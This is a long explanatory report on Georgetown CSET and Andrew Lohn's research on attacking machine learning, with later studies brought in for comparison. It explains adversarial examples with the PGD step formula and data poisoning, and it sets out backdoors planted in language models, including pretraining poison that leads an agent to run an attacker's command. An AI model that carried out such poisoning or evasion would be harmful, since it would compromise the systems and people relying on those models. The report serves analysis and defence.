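# Georgetown CSET's work on machine learning security and data poisoning for national security

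## From nuclear workshops to a primer on hacking AI, 2017 to 2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organisation at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security, starting with artificial intelligence and advanced computing. Part of its work is on the security of machine learning, including how an enemy could make a military's models fail and what a government can do about it. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that a computer has adjusted to fit example data. Its rules aren't written by hand, and in a large model they are hard to work out from the parameters.

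Andrew Lohn, an electrical engineer, is the central figure in this work. According to his CSET profile, he worked on materials science and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA and elsewhere before joining the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. At RAND he used AI to route drones and to identify whale calls (World Economic Forum, 2018). He then moved to CSET and later served, under an agreement with CSET, on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president.

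His earliest writing on the subject concerned nuclear weapons and touched on early warning systems, which are the satellites, radars, software and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. If leaders believe a false alarm, they may order retaliation for an attack that never happened.

### The RAND workshops

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) reported on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people met in Santa Monica to imagine the nuclear rivalries of the coming decades, including one in which Pakistan successfully uses tactical nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion. Nineteen met in San Francisco, where AI researchers outnumbered national security specialists. Fifteen met in Arlington, including people from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

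The San Francisco group split over whether AI could find and follow an enemy's mobile missile launchers. One subgroup, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that a second cannot easily tell from real examples. This subgroup held that nearly all machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so a state could use that weakness to keep its launchers hidden. When given the tracking problem, the Arlington group preferred to attack the enemy's sensors and communications rather than its AI. Its participants reached no consensus on the deception techniques, and Geist and Lohn thought this might be because few of them knew the technical details.

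Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance would still be too hard for AI in 2040, because data would be scarce and decoys plentiful. "Alarmists" expected AI to upset the balance, perhaps even if it didn't work well, since a rival only has to believe that its launchers are exposed. Some of them opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" were concerned with what happens when an enemy tries to make the AI fail, a question Lohn later pursued at CSET. Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers in their sample worried about safety more than most engineers do, which would mean that Complacents were underrepresented.

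Subverting an enemy's AI can make nuclear war more or less likely. Strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or escalate, depends heavily on forces that an enemy cannot find. Mobile launchers are hard to destroy even when someone has just seen them, because they drive away while the weapon is in flight. In RAND's modelling, covering a single launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton ones, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. Good tracking combined with nearby weapons would therefore threaten the launchers, and their owner might feel pressed to fire before losing them. If the owner can disguise the launchers so that the tracking model misses them, that pressure eases and both sides are safer. However, a state that believes it can hide its own first strike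 from a rival's AI gains a reason to attempt one. Both effects depend on what governments believe, so an owner who wrongly trusts the disguise will feel less pressure to fire even though its launchers are still exposed.

In the second half of the paper, Geist and Lohn considered an AI that advises leaders on escalation but has no connection to the launchers. A program had already beaten the world's best Go player. They reasoned that by 2040 a program might play parts of a military wargame better than any person, and that commanders who had watched it do so would give its suggestions at least as much weight as a human adviser's, whether or not the suggestions deserved it. Workshop participants disagreed about whether leaders would ever accept such advice, and younger participants seemed more ready to imagine that they would.

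This job differs from planning a car journey in two ways. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so the adviser would have no real examples to learn from, a problem human advisers share. It would also have an opponent who wants it to be wrong. The opponent might hack the computers and change data on the way in or out. It might poison the training data, for instance by behaving for a time in ways that set a false precedent. Or it might control what the system observes without tampering with the system itself, by moving forces in a certain pattern or issuing statements in a certain order. Geist and Lohn granted that this last method is harder than doctoring a photograph, where the attacker knows exactly what the inputs are. In their worst case, an attacker is convinced it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would judge safe while the missiles were already on their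 way.

Geist and Lohn also saw possible benefits. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet early warning system falsely reported an American attack. Such errors are most dangerous when a state plans to launch its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, and AI that made warning more reliable would reduce the danger. Geist and Lohn called this a mixed blessing, because a government confident that it could predict escalation might take more risks. They also raised the idea of giving the rival a copy of the advisory algorithm to prevent miscalculation. The rival could then provoke right up to the threshold, or search the copy for weaknesses. They replied that designers should assume the enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway.

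These are expert opinions about a date more than twenty years away. The experimental results behind them came mostly from image recognition and antivirus software, and applying them to nuclear advice is an analogy. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) gave general readers a more everyday example, in which an adversary can lead an AI to the wrong conclusion by choosing how a vehicle is painted before someone photographs it.

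### The primer and the triceratops

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer CSET published in December 2020, explains attacks on machine learning to policymakers. It does not discuss nuclear early warning, so any bearing it has on the RAND scenarios must be inferred.

Lohn began by explaining how a model is built and used. Developers first collect data, for example from a surveillance drone or a social network. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which may number from a handful to hundreds of billions, until the outputs match the patterns in the data, including any unwanted ones. The developers then install the model in a larger system. A self-driving car, for example, may have one model for video, another for laser or radar, a third that combines them, and a driver who can overrule the result.

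He borrowed the usual division of computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. An availability attack makes the model run slowly or stop. A confidentiality attack extracts secrets by watching inputs and outputs. With enough of them, an attacker can build a near copy of the model, work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data, or reconstruct a face from a name. An integrity attack makes the model give wrong answers, commonly through data poisoning, which alters the data the model learns from, or evasion, which alters the input to the finished model. An input altered for evasion is called an adversarial example, and a person often cannot see the change.

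To show how easy evasion is, Lohn took a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall. A common image classifier labelled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a reasonable guess because it had no label for universities. After a series of small pixel changes, the picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. Lohn's team made many versions of the attack in an afternoon. None needed more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on a free Google service.

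The method was projected gradient descent. In its standard form, one step looks like this:

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ − α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, c) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and c is the label the attacker wants, "triceratops". The loss L measures how far the model's output is from c. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount α in the opposite direction to lower the loss. The projection P then brings back any value that differs from the original photograph by more than a set limit ε, which keeps the change invisible. Then the step repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation but adjusts the parameters while the data stay fixed. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer sets c to the correct label and changes the minus sign to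 a plus.

Tiny changes can have such a large effect because there are so many of them. Lohn made this point in words, noting that each pixel is an input and so another opening for the attacker. A toy model gives the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.001. The attacker moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the score gives the log-odds between two labels, that turns an even guess into 82% confidence. Random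 changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.004. With ten inputs instead of 150,528, even the best changes would shift it by only 0.0001. Real neural networks are not linear, but they are almost linear over very small changes, with the gradient in place of the weights. The repeated steps correct for the difference.

### Why Lohn looked outside the model for safety

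Lohn drew four findings for policymakers. First, machine learning brings new risks, which they should weigh case by case without banning the technology, since more people have reason to attack a weapon than a film recommender. Second, new defences may bring only a short-term advantage. Third, robustness is most likely to come from system-level defences, meaning redundant parts and human checks around the model. Fourth, the benefits of attacking other countries' models often do not outweigh the drawbacks, because the United States has the most to lose if such attacks become normal and might alienate the AI researchers it hopes to recruit. The fourth finding is a political judgement, which the Healy Hall experiment neither supports nor contradicts.

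A programmer can fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line and sending out a patch, but an adversarial example needs no faulty line because it exploits the way thousands of parameters combine. Lohn thought that even the best-trained models have a seemingly endless supply of imperfections to exploit. Retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it. Defences also tend to be narrow, so one that works against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may fail against those who limit the maximum. Lohn likened the problem to flaws in computer hardware, which are hard to fix, and concluded that designers should expect some components to fail under attack and build the system as a whole to survive those failures.

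His example was research showing that stickers on a stop sign could make a car's vision model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The misreading causes a crash only if the car then drives into a busy junction. The car can still brake if its software takes into account that junctions usually have stop signs, if it detects cross-traffic by laser, or if it registers other cars stopping, although each of these components may have its own weaknesses.

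Redundancy works to the extent that the components fail separately. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of defeating each of three checks, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If an altered picture that defeats one check also defeats the other two, the chance is still one in ten. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports shared failures of this kind. Its altered photographs misled commercial models that read images and text together. One photograph of Donald Trump, altered so that a model would read it as resembling Elon Musk, also led Google's reverse image search to return results about Musk. If a model had checked its answer with that search, the results would have supported its mistake. A laser would not have this problem, because it measures distance regardless of what is on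 the sign. Lohn's argument is therefore strong where the redundant parts rely on different physical signals, and much weaker where they are several models processing the same picture. He did warn that attackers can compromise several systems at once or find a single point of failure.

Human reviewers can also miss plausible errors. Anyone would question a triceratops on the Georgetown campus, but far fewer people would question the label "lorry" on a missile launcher. If someone has to examine every image anyway, the model saves no work. The car can also stop, which is fairly safe, while many military decisions have no comparable fallback.

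### Attacks without a copy

Lohn's demonstration relied on an exact copy of the model he was attacking, which he acknowledged was its main limit. He compared using the copy to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. Without a copy, an attacker can use a similar model to make the altered image and hope that it also fools the target. Lohn expected that other classifiers would probably misclassify the altered image of Healy Hall, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" would be harder.

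Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026, on much stronger models. They used only publicly available image models to alter photographs of ten public figures, aiming to make each person register as one of the other nine. They then showed the 90 results to four systems in public use. The attack required no knowledge of how those systems worked internally. The systems failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the person the attackers had chosen in 22% to 54%. Lohn's distinction still holds, but a model is less protected by attackers' lack of a copy than a reader of the primer might have hoped.

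In the RAND scenarios, the gap slightly favours the stabilising use of deception, though neither Lohn nor Zhang and colleagues draw this inference. This is because any wrong label will help the owner of a hidden launcher, while an attacker who wants an AI adviser to call a launch harmless needs one particular wrong answer. The advantage disappears if the model has only two answers, "attack" and "no attack", and a comparison between celebrity portraits and missile data is weak evidence.

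Lohn also changed the image file directly. An enemy would usually have to alter something in the physical world and rely on a camera to pick it up, and he acknowledged that the difficulty of delivering an attack varies. CSET later addressed that difficulty in a desert field test.

### Are defenders still losing?

Lohn wrote in 2020 that defenders appeared to be losing. Research from 2025 and 2026 on small changes to images mostly supports this view, though defences do provide useful protection. The leading defence is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the most robust model classified 75.28% correctly under a standard set of attacks. On ImageNet, which has more detailed images and a thousand classes, the best figure was 62.12%, even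 though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Lohn had warned that defences that look promising on simple images may not carry over to more complex ones.

Making a model more robust also makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. The ImageNet model with the best score under attack got 78.80% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 91.00% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared hardened ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. In a 2025 presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev told organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and robustness and must choose their priorities.

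Another doubt about hardened models is that they can resist tiny changes to an image and still categorize images in ways that people would not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which two of four leading robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked sixty people to label them. The four classifiers had kept between 42% and 62% accuracy under attack. Each matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, on the images built to set it against another classifier, while the majority view of other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh, since the researchers searched for each model's weak spots. But 17 other robust models that played no part in the search agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people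 agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Meanwhile, finding attacks has become less laborious. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, tests whether AI models can break published defences on their own. Working on the code that researchers had released, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the defences and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Both are now well behind the best models.

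Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Position* that even the simple problem of small image changes remains "largely unsolved" after a decade, and that language models are harder to defend because nothing limits what an attacker may type. They were also uneasy about the remedy Lohn favoured. Companies increasingly surround their models with layers of filters and keep the details secret, which protects users, but the added complexity and secrecy make the systems harder to test properly. A classified military system, closed to outside researchers, would be even harder to test.

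## Poisoned data, models and code: the 2021 report and later experiments

The attack on the Healy Hall photograph started from a finished model that its makers had built honestly. Six months after the primer, CSET turned to what goes into a model before it is finished. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) argued that developers use datasets, trained models and code from strangers without checking them, that governments already attack ordinary software through its suppliers, and that machine learning developers should expect the same kind of attack.

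### Borrowed parts

In 2016 Google's engineers found that a neural network could do the work of the company's translation software with 500 lines of code instead of 500,000, and translate more accurately. The 500 lines were enough because they relied on a great deal of outside material, including TensorFlow, a 2.5-million-line library of ready-made code. Developers borrow data too. ImageNet, the usual starting point for work on detailed photographs, holds over 14 million pictures that people labelled by hand. Developers also borrow models that others have already trained (pretrained models) and adapt them to new tasks with a little extra training, called fine-tuning.

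These borrowed parts make up the machine learning supply chain. Lohn sketched the supply chain of an imaginary language system, which depended on Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's library alone had almost a thousand contributors. Lohn thought it virtually impossible for the system's builder to find out who had shaped every part.

Ordinary software has the same weakness, and attackers have often exploited it. Russian hackers had recently entered many American companies and government agencies through SolarWinds, a supplier of network software. At Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, intruders whom Lohn linked to China had added a secret password to the company's code. The password looked like leftover debugging code, and nobody noticed it for two years. The intruders had also changed how the code generated one of its random numbers, which let them decrypt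 customers' traffic. NotPetya, Russian malware that spread through the software supply chain, did more financial damage than any earlier cyberattack. People without government backing can carry out such attacks too. In 2016 an undergraduate released code under names similar to those of popular libraries and infected 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

These precedents are better evidence about attacks on libraries than about data poisoning. In every case the attacker altered code and could specify what it would do. Poisoned data only influences a training process that the attacker doesn't control, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. The argument about data poisoning therefore has to rely on experiments.

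### Data, pretrained models and libraries

The crudest way to poison a dataset is to change its labels. Lohn imagined a data collector who labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet", so that a model trained on it will tend to mistake that fighter for an airliner. He thought this might be too easy to detect, because anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. A subtler attacker adds a mark to some of the pictures to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains that mark, called the trigger. In one experiment Lohn cited, the trigger was a particular pair of glasses, and people who wore them fooled a face recognition system.

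An attacker can also poison a model while leaving every label correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits how a network turns each picture into a list of numbers before it picks a label. The attacker chooses a picture of a plane, then alters a picture of a frog until the network's numbers for it nearly match those for the plane. The change is so slight that the picture still looks like a frog, and it joins the training data labelled "frog", so a reviewer would see nothing wrong. As the model learns to label those numbers "frog", it starts to label the plane "frog" too, because the plane's numbers are so similar. The attack took one altered picture when the victim was adapting a pretrained model, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

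Lohn's summary, that the trick makes a computer misclassify planes as frogs, slightly overstates what the attack can do. The method targets one particular picture and leaves the model's other answers unchanged, so the attacker has to know in advance which picture the model will be given. That is a serious obstacle if a drone has yet to take the picture. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, published a year before Lohn's report, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared the existing methods under common conditions. They found that success depended heavily on the details of each test, and warned that the methods might not work in realistic settings.

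Poison is harder to find in a pretrained model because the user receives it as a mass of numbers. Its maker may not publish the training data, or may publish a clean dataset after training on a different one. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in language models that others would fine-tune to judge reviews or detect spam and abusive comments. Adding an odd letter combination such as "cf" to a review could then determine whether the model called it positive or negative. The backdoors survived fine-tuning even when the attackers knew little about how the victim would do it, partly because ordinary training data doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't correct the model's response to it.

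Many machine learning libraries download datasets and models for the user, and in 2021 they generally didn't check that the right file had arrived. The standard check is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Some libraries did check, but with MD5, a hashing method that cryptographers had broken 15 years earlier. An attacker can now prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash and swap them later. This only works if the attacker helped make the harmless file, so MD5 will still usually detect when an outsider replaces someone else's file. A modern hash prevents this attack, but it only confirms that the file is the one its publisher meant to send, so it won't detect a backdoor in the publisher's own model.

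TensorFlow's security page listed six vulnerabilities for 2018, two for 2019 and 34 for 2020. The jump is weak evidence that the code got worse, because the count also rises when people look harder for flaws. But the flaws were real, and TensorFlow also inherits flaws from the libraries it depends on. In 2019, researchers found a vulnerability in NumPy, which most machine learning software uses for arithmetic, that let attackers run any code. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

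One flaw that Lohn described is specific to image software. Inception, a well-known classifier, accepts only pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so a library has to shrink anything larger. If a photograph measures 2,990 by 2,990 pixels, a poorly designed routine keeps one pixel from each ten-by-ten block and ignores the other 99. An attacker can then control the whole image that the model receives by overwriting only the pixels that the routine keeps, which are 1% of the photograph. A person looking at the altered photograph sees the Georgetown campus, while the model receives a picture of a triceratops. In the primer's similar example, the classifier misidentified a building. Here it correctly identifies the dinosaur in the picture it receives, so a more robust model would not help.

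*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described this attack four years before the CSET report. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) found that some common systems were still vulnerable to it by default, and that the defences were trivial for anyone who knew about the problem. For example, if the resizing routine averages each block of 100 pixels, the planted pixel contributes only 1% of the result. The resizing flaw is therefore about as easy to deal with as a wrong label, whereas careful inspection can miss altered frog images and backdoored models.

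### How much poison is enough?

Lohn wrote that attackers could take control of an application when they wished by manipulating "even a few data points." He also admitted that it was difficult to know exactly how serious the risks were. Researchers have since studied how attackers could get bad data into a training set and measured how much it takes to compromise a model.

A dataset of web images is often a list of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the domain name behind an address has lapsed, whoever buys it decides which picture the next user gets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two big datasets. In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02%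 and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. They knew of no real attack of this kind. They calculated how much data an attacker could control, and relied on earlier work for the claim that 0.01% can do harm. Six of the ten datasets then adopted hash checks, the kind of basic precaution that Lohn had found missing from libraries.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on more text, as they are in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training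 set. Each document consisted of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A backdoored model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

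*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found limits to this rule. Its fine-tuning experiments taught models to answer "Michael" in German. The attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and close to that minimum, dilution with clean data reduced its effect. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect weakened as clean data pushed the average below one poisoned example per batch (the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update). With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description when an attack uses somewhat more than the minimum.

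Souly and colleagues placed the poison in the training data themselves. An outsider would have to publish it on the web and hope that it survives collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections, using simulated comments so as not to deface real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages. Software that extracts the text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

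0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Automated posting could do this. The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances, since it assumes he can post on every page with comments, and some sites require an account. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In a further test, this removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

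Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. They found that further training on clean data weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic described the planted behaviours as low-stakes.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text containing 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The poison had no visible effect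 on the model's ordinary abilities, so a standard test of those abilities would not have revealed it.

That 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a rarer trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. With that trigger, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time at the full amount. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed for a backdoor that produced gibberish, it succeeded only 1.4% of the time, although the backdoor survived the whole training process.

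The two 2026 studies of web text found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues biased models towards one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that later training removed more of the bias from larger models. Perhaps clean data can correct a preference because it comes up often enough in ordinary training, whereas a response to a rare trigger does not. Neither study tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

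Lohn was right that the poisoned share of the training data can be tiny. The evidence that an attacker can control an application "when desired" is weaker. The attacks that needed the fewest poisoned examples used a backdoor that only spoils the model's output, while the one that produced a harmful action needed far more than a few data points. These later experiments also used language models, so their numbers may not apply to models that process images or radar.

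### What governments did

Three of Lohn's ten recommendations concern finding attacks before an enemy uses them. He wanted more government funding for research into new attacks, competitions to detect them, and "red teams" of AI specialists who attack their own side's systems for practice. Four others would help officials find out what their systems contain: staff who specialise in the supply chain, monitoring of who makes and distributes the parts, a list of the most critical parts, and a repository of checked versions. He also asked for grants to clean up widely used code and data. The remaining two concern foreign policy. One was to open talks on which targets should be off-limits, starting with data for self-driving cars, because attacks on that data would mainly endanger civilians. The other was to keep the United States dominant in sharing platforms such as GitHub, which meant not driving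 rivals to build their own.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had already announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoored models, in 2019. The programme paid teams to build detectors, which NIST tested on a mixture of clean and backdoored models. Lohn called TrojAI a good first step and the only competition of its kind he had found, but noted that it used only the simplest image models. It later added models for language, malware detection and game-like environments, and in 2024 large language models.

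In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) described two main approaches to detecting trojans. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is fast but becomes less reliable as models grow. The other works backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger, which takes much more computing and was arguably more successful. Both are complicated by the accidental triggers that clean models pick up. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake that for sabotage.

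The results for language models depended heavily on the test. Detectors usually score 1.0 if they rank every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. Four teams scored 1.0 on the official set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on twelve models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to chance. This is worrying because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable backdoor. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had barely lowered most detectors' scores.

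Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and Reese and colleagues called large language models a "security crisis". The programme did not test models above about seven billion parameters. *ToxScreen* (2026) has since provided a set of poisoned language models for testing detection when the defender has no access to the training data. Some of these models did unusually badly on tests of truthfulness or became easier to jailbreak, which gives defenders possible signs of poisoning to check for.

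Progress on red teams is harder to see. Lohn had said that the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) should consider them. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues were still telling organisations they needed a dedicated AI red team or a certification body.

In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners published guidance called *AI Data Security*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarized its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change that leaves a model's training data out of date. Lohn had already covered the first two. The controls that the guidance recommends are voluntary.

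Congress went further in December 2025 with the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems that addresses risks including data poisoning and counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days. Section 1513 orders a security framework for the AI that the department buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the department must then write this framework into its contracting rules, so that it binds the companies that develop or host the systems.

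These measures overlap with Lohn's list, but that is poor evidence that he inspired them. TrojAI was under way before he wrote, and SolarWinds had already given Congress a reason to worry about suppliers. Lohn ranked a repository of checked data, models and libraries above a list of critical parts, but the repository does not appear in the Congressional Research Service's summary of either section. Contracting rules can require a supplier to disclose where a model came from and who handled it, but they can't yet require proof that it has no backdoor, because TrojAI ended without a test that could establish this.

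## Testing attacks on overhead imagery, 2022 to 2023

Someone who wants to hide a lorry from a drone usually can't edit the image file the way Lohn did with Healy Hall. They have to put something on or near the lorry that will still fool the software after the printer, sunlight and camera have slightly changed how it looks. In June 2022, Lohn and four researchers at RAND, his former employer, reported tests of whether printed patterns could fool software that finds vehicles in aerial images (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*).

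The patterns were adversarial patches, which change only one region of a picture but can change it as much as the attacker likes. This makes them easy to see and fairly easy to print.

### The desert test

The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. All four had been trained on a large set of everyday photographs. Three were then trained further, one on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert.

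To make a patch, the researchers first recorded the detector's output on clean images. They then used projected gradient descent to adjust the patch's pixels so that the detector's output would differ as much as possible from the recorded output. Nearly every patch took 150,000 steps. They made two patches for each version of the detector, one 160 pixels square and one 320 pixels square.

The patches worked well when the researchers pasted them into image files. The table shows the scores on two of the datasets, with patches of random colours for comparison. Average precision drops when the detector gives false boxes high confidence scores alongside the true ones, and average recall drops when it misses real vehicles.

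| Images | Score | No patch | Small, random | Small, optimised | Large, random | Large, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humvee, from a drone | Precision | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| | Recall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Cars, from aircraft | Precision | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| | Recall | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

On the Humvee pictures, precision fell sharply but recall barely changed, because the detector still found the Humvee but also reported many vehicles that weren't there. These false detections might waste an analyst's time, but they would not conceal a missile launcher. On the aircraft pictures, however, the large patch made the detector miss nearly all the cars. Some of that effect came from obstruction, since a random patch of the same size cut recall from 0.62 to 0.38.

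The researchers ran the physical test on a property in Kern County, California, with a Jeep Wrangler. A drone photographer shot 22 videos of the Jeep driving around, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with glare, dust and occasional trees in the way. The team printed patches up to four feet square on paper and fabric, and either fixed them to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. They then ran all four versions of the detector on the footage.

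The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked. In the frames they published, the version of the detector trained on satellite images usually still labelled the Jeep as some kind of truck, and it drew no false boxes on the patch.

To check whether a bad print explained the failure, the researchers photographed the patches close up with a phone. These photos produced false detections, while a photo of a blank wall produced none. The attack also worked when they digitally pasted a patch into a desert image. It failed only when the drone's camera photographed the patch in a real scene.

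Hartnett and colleagues thought the most likely cause was scale. Each pixel of the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide pasted into one covers a square 48 metres across. The printed patch was 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller. If the drone's camera took in a strip of ground 200 metres wide from 400 feet, each pixel in an ordinary high-definition frame, which is 1,920 pixels wide, would cover about 10 centimetres. The patch would then be only 12 pixels wide, and most of its optimised pattern would be lost.

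The attack was fragile even in a purely digital example, where shrinking either the patch or the image behind it to 89.5% of its original size eliminated the effect.

### How much the failure proves

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated", but they acknowledged the limits of their evidence. They judged the footage by inspecting frames and did not calculate a success rate. They trained each detector for only one to eight hours on a graphics processor, and the satellite version had a precision of 0.05 on clean images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same dataset. They argued that many real users will also make do with lightly adapted models. This is a fair answer to doubts about the defender's detectors, but it doesn't address doubts about the attacks.

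The attacker's preparation was the weaker part of the test. A technique called expectation over transformation randomly resizes, rotates and brightens a patch during optimisation so that it works under varied conditions. The researchers used it for one of the eight patches, varying only the size, from half to double, and saw no improvement. If the 12-pixel estimate is roughly right, that range was far too narrow. They suspected that patches would work poorly across a wide range of real conditions even with vastly greater resources, but they called this conjecture.

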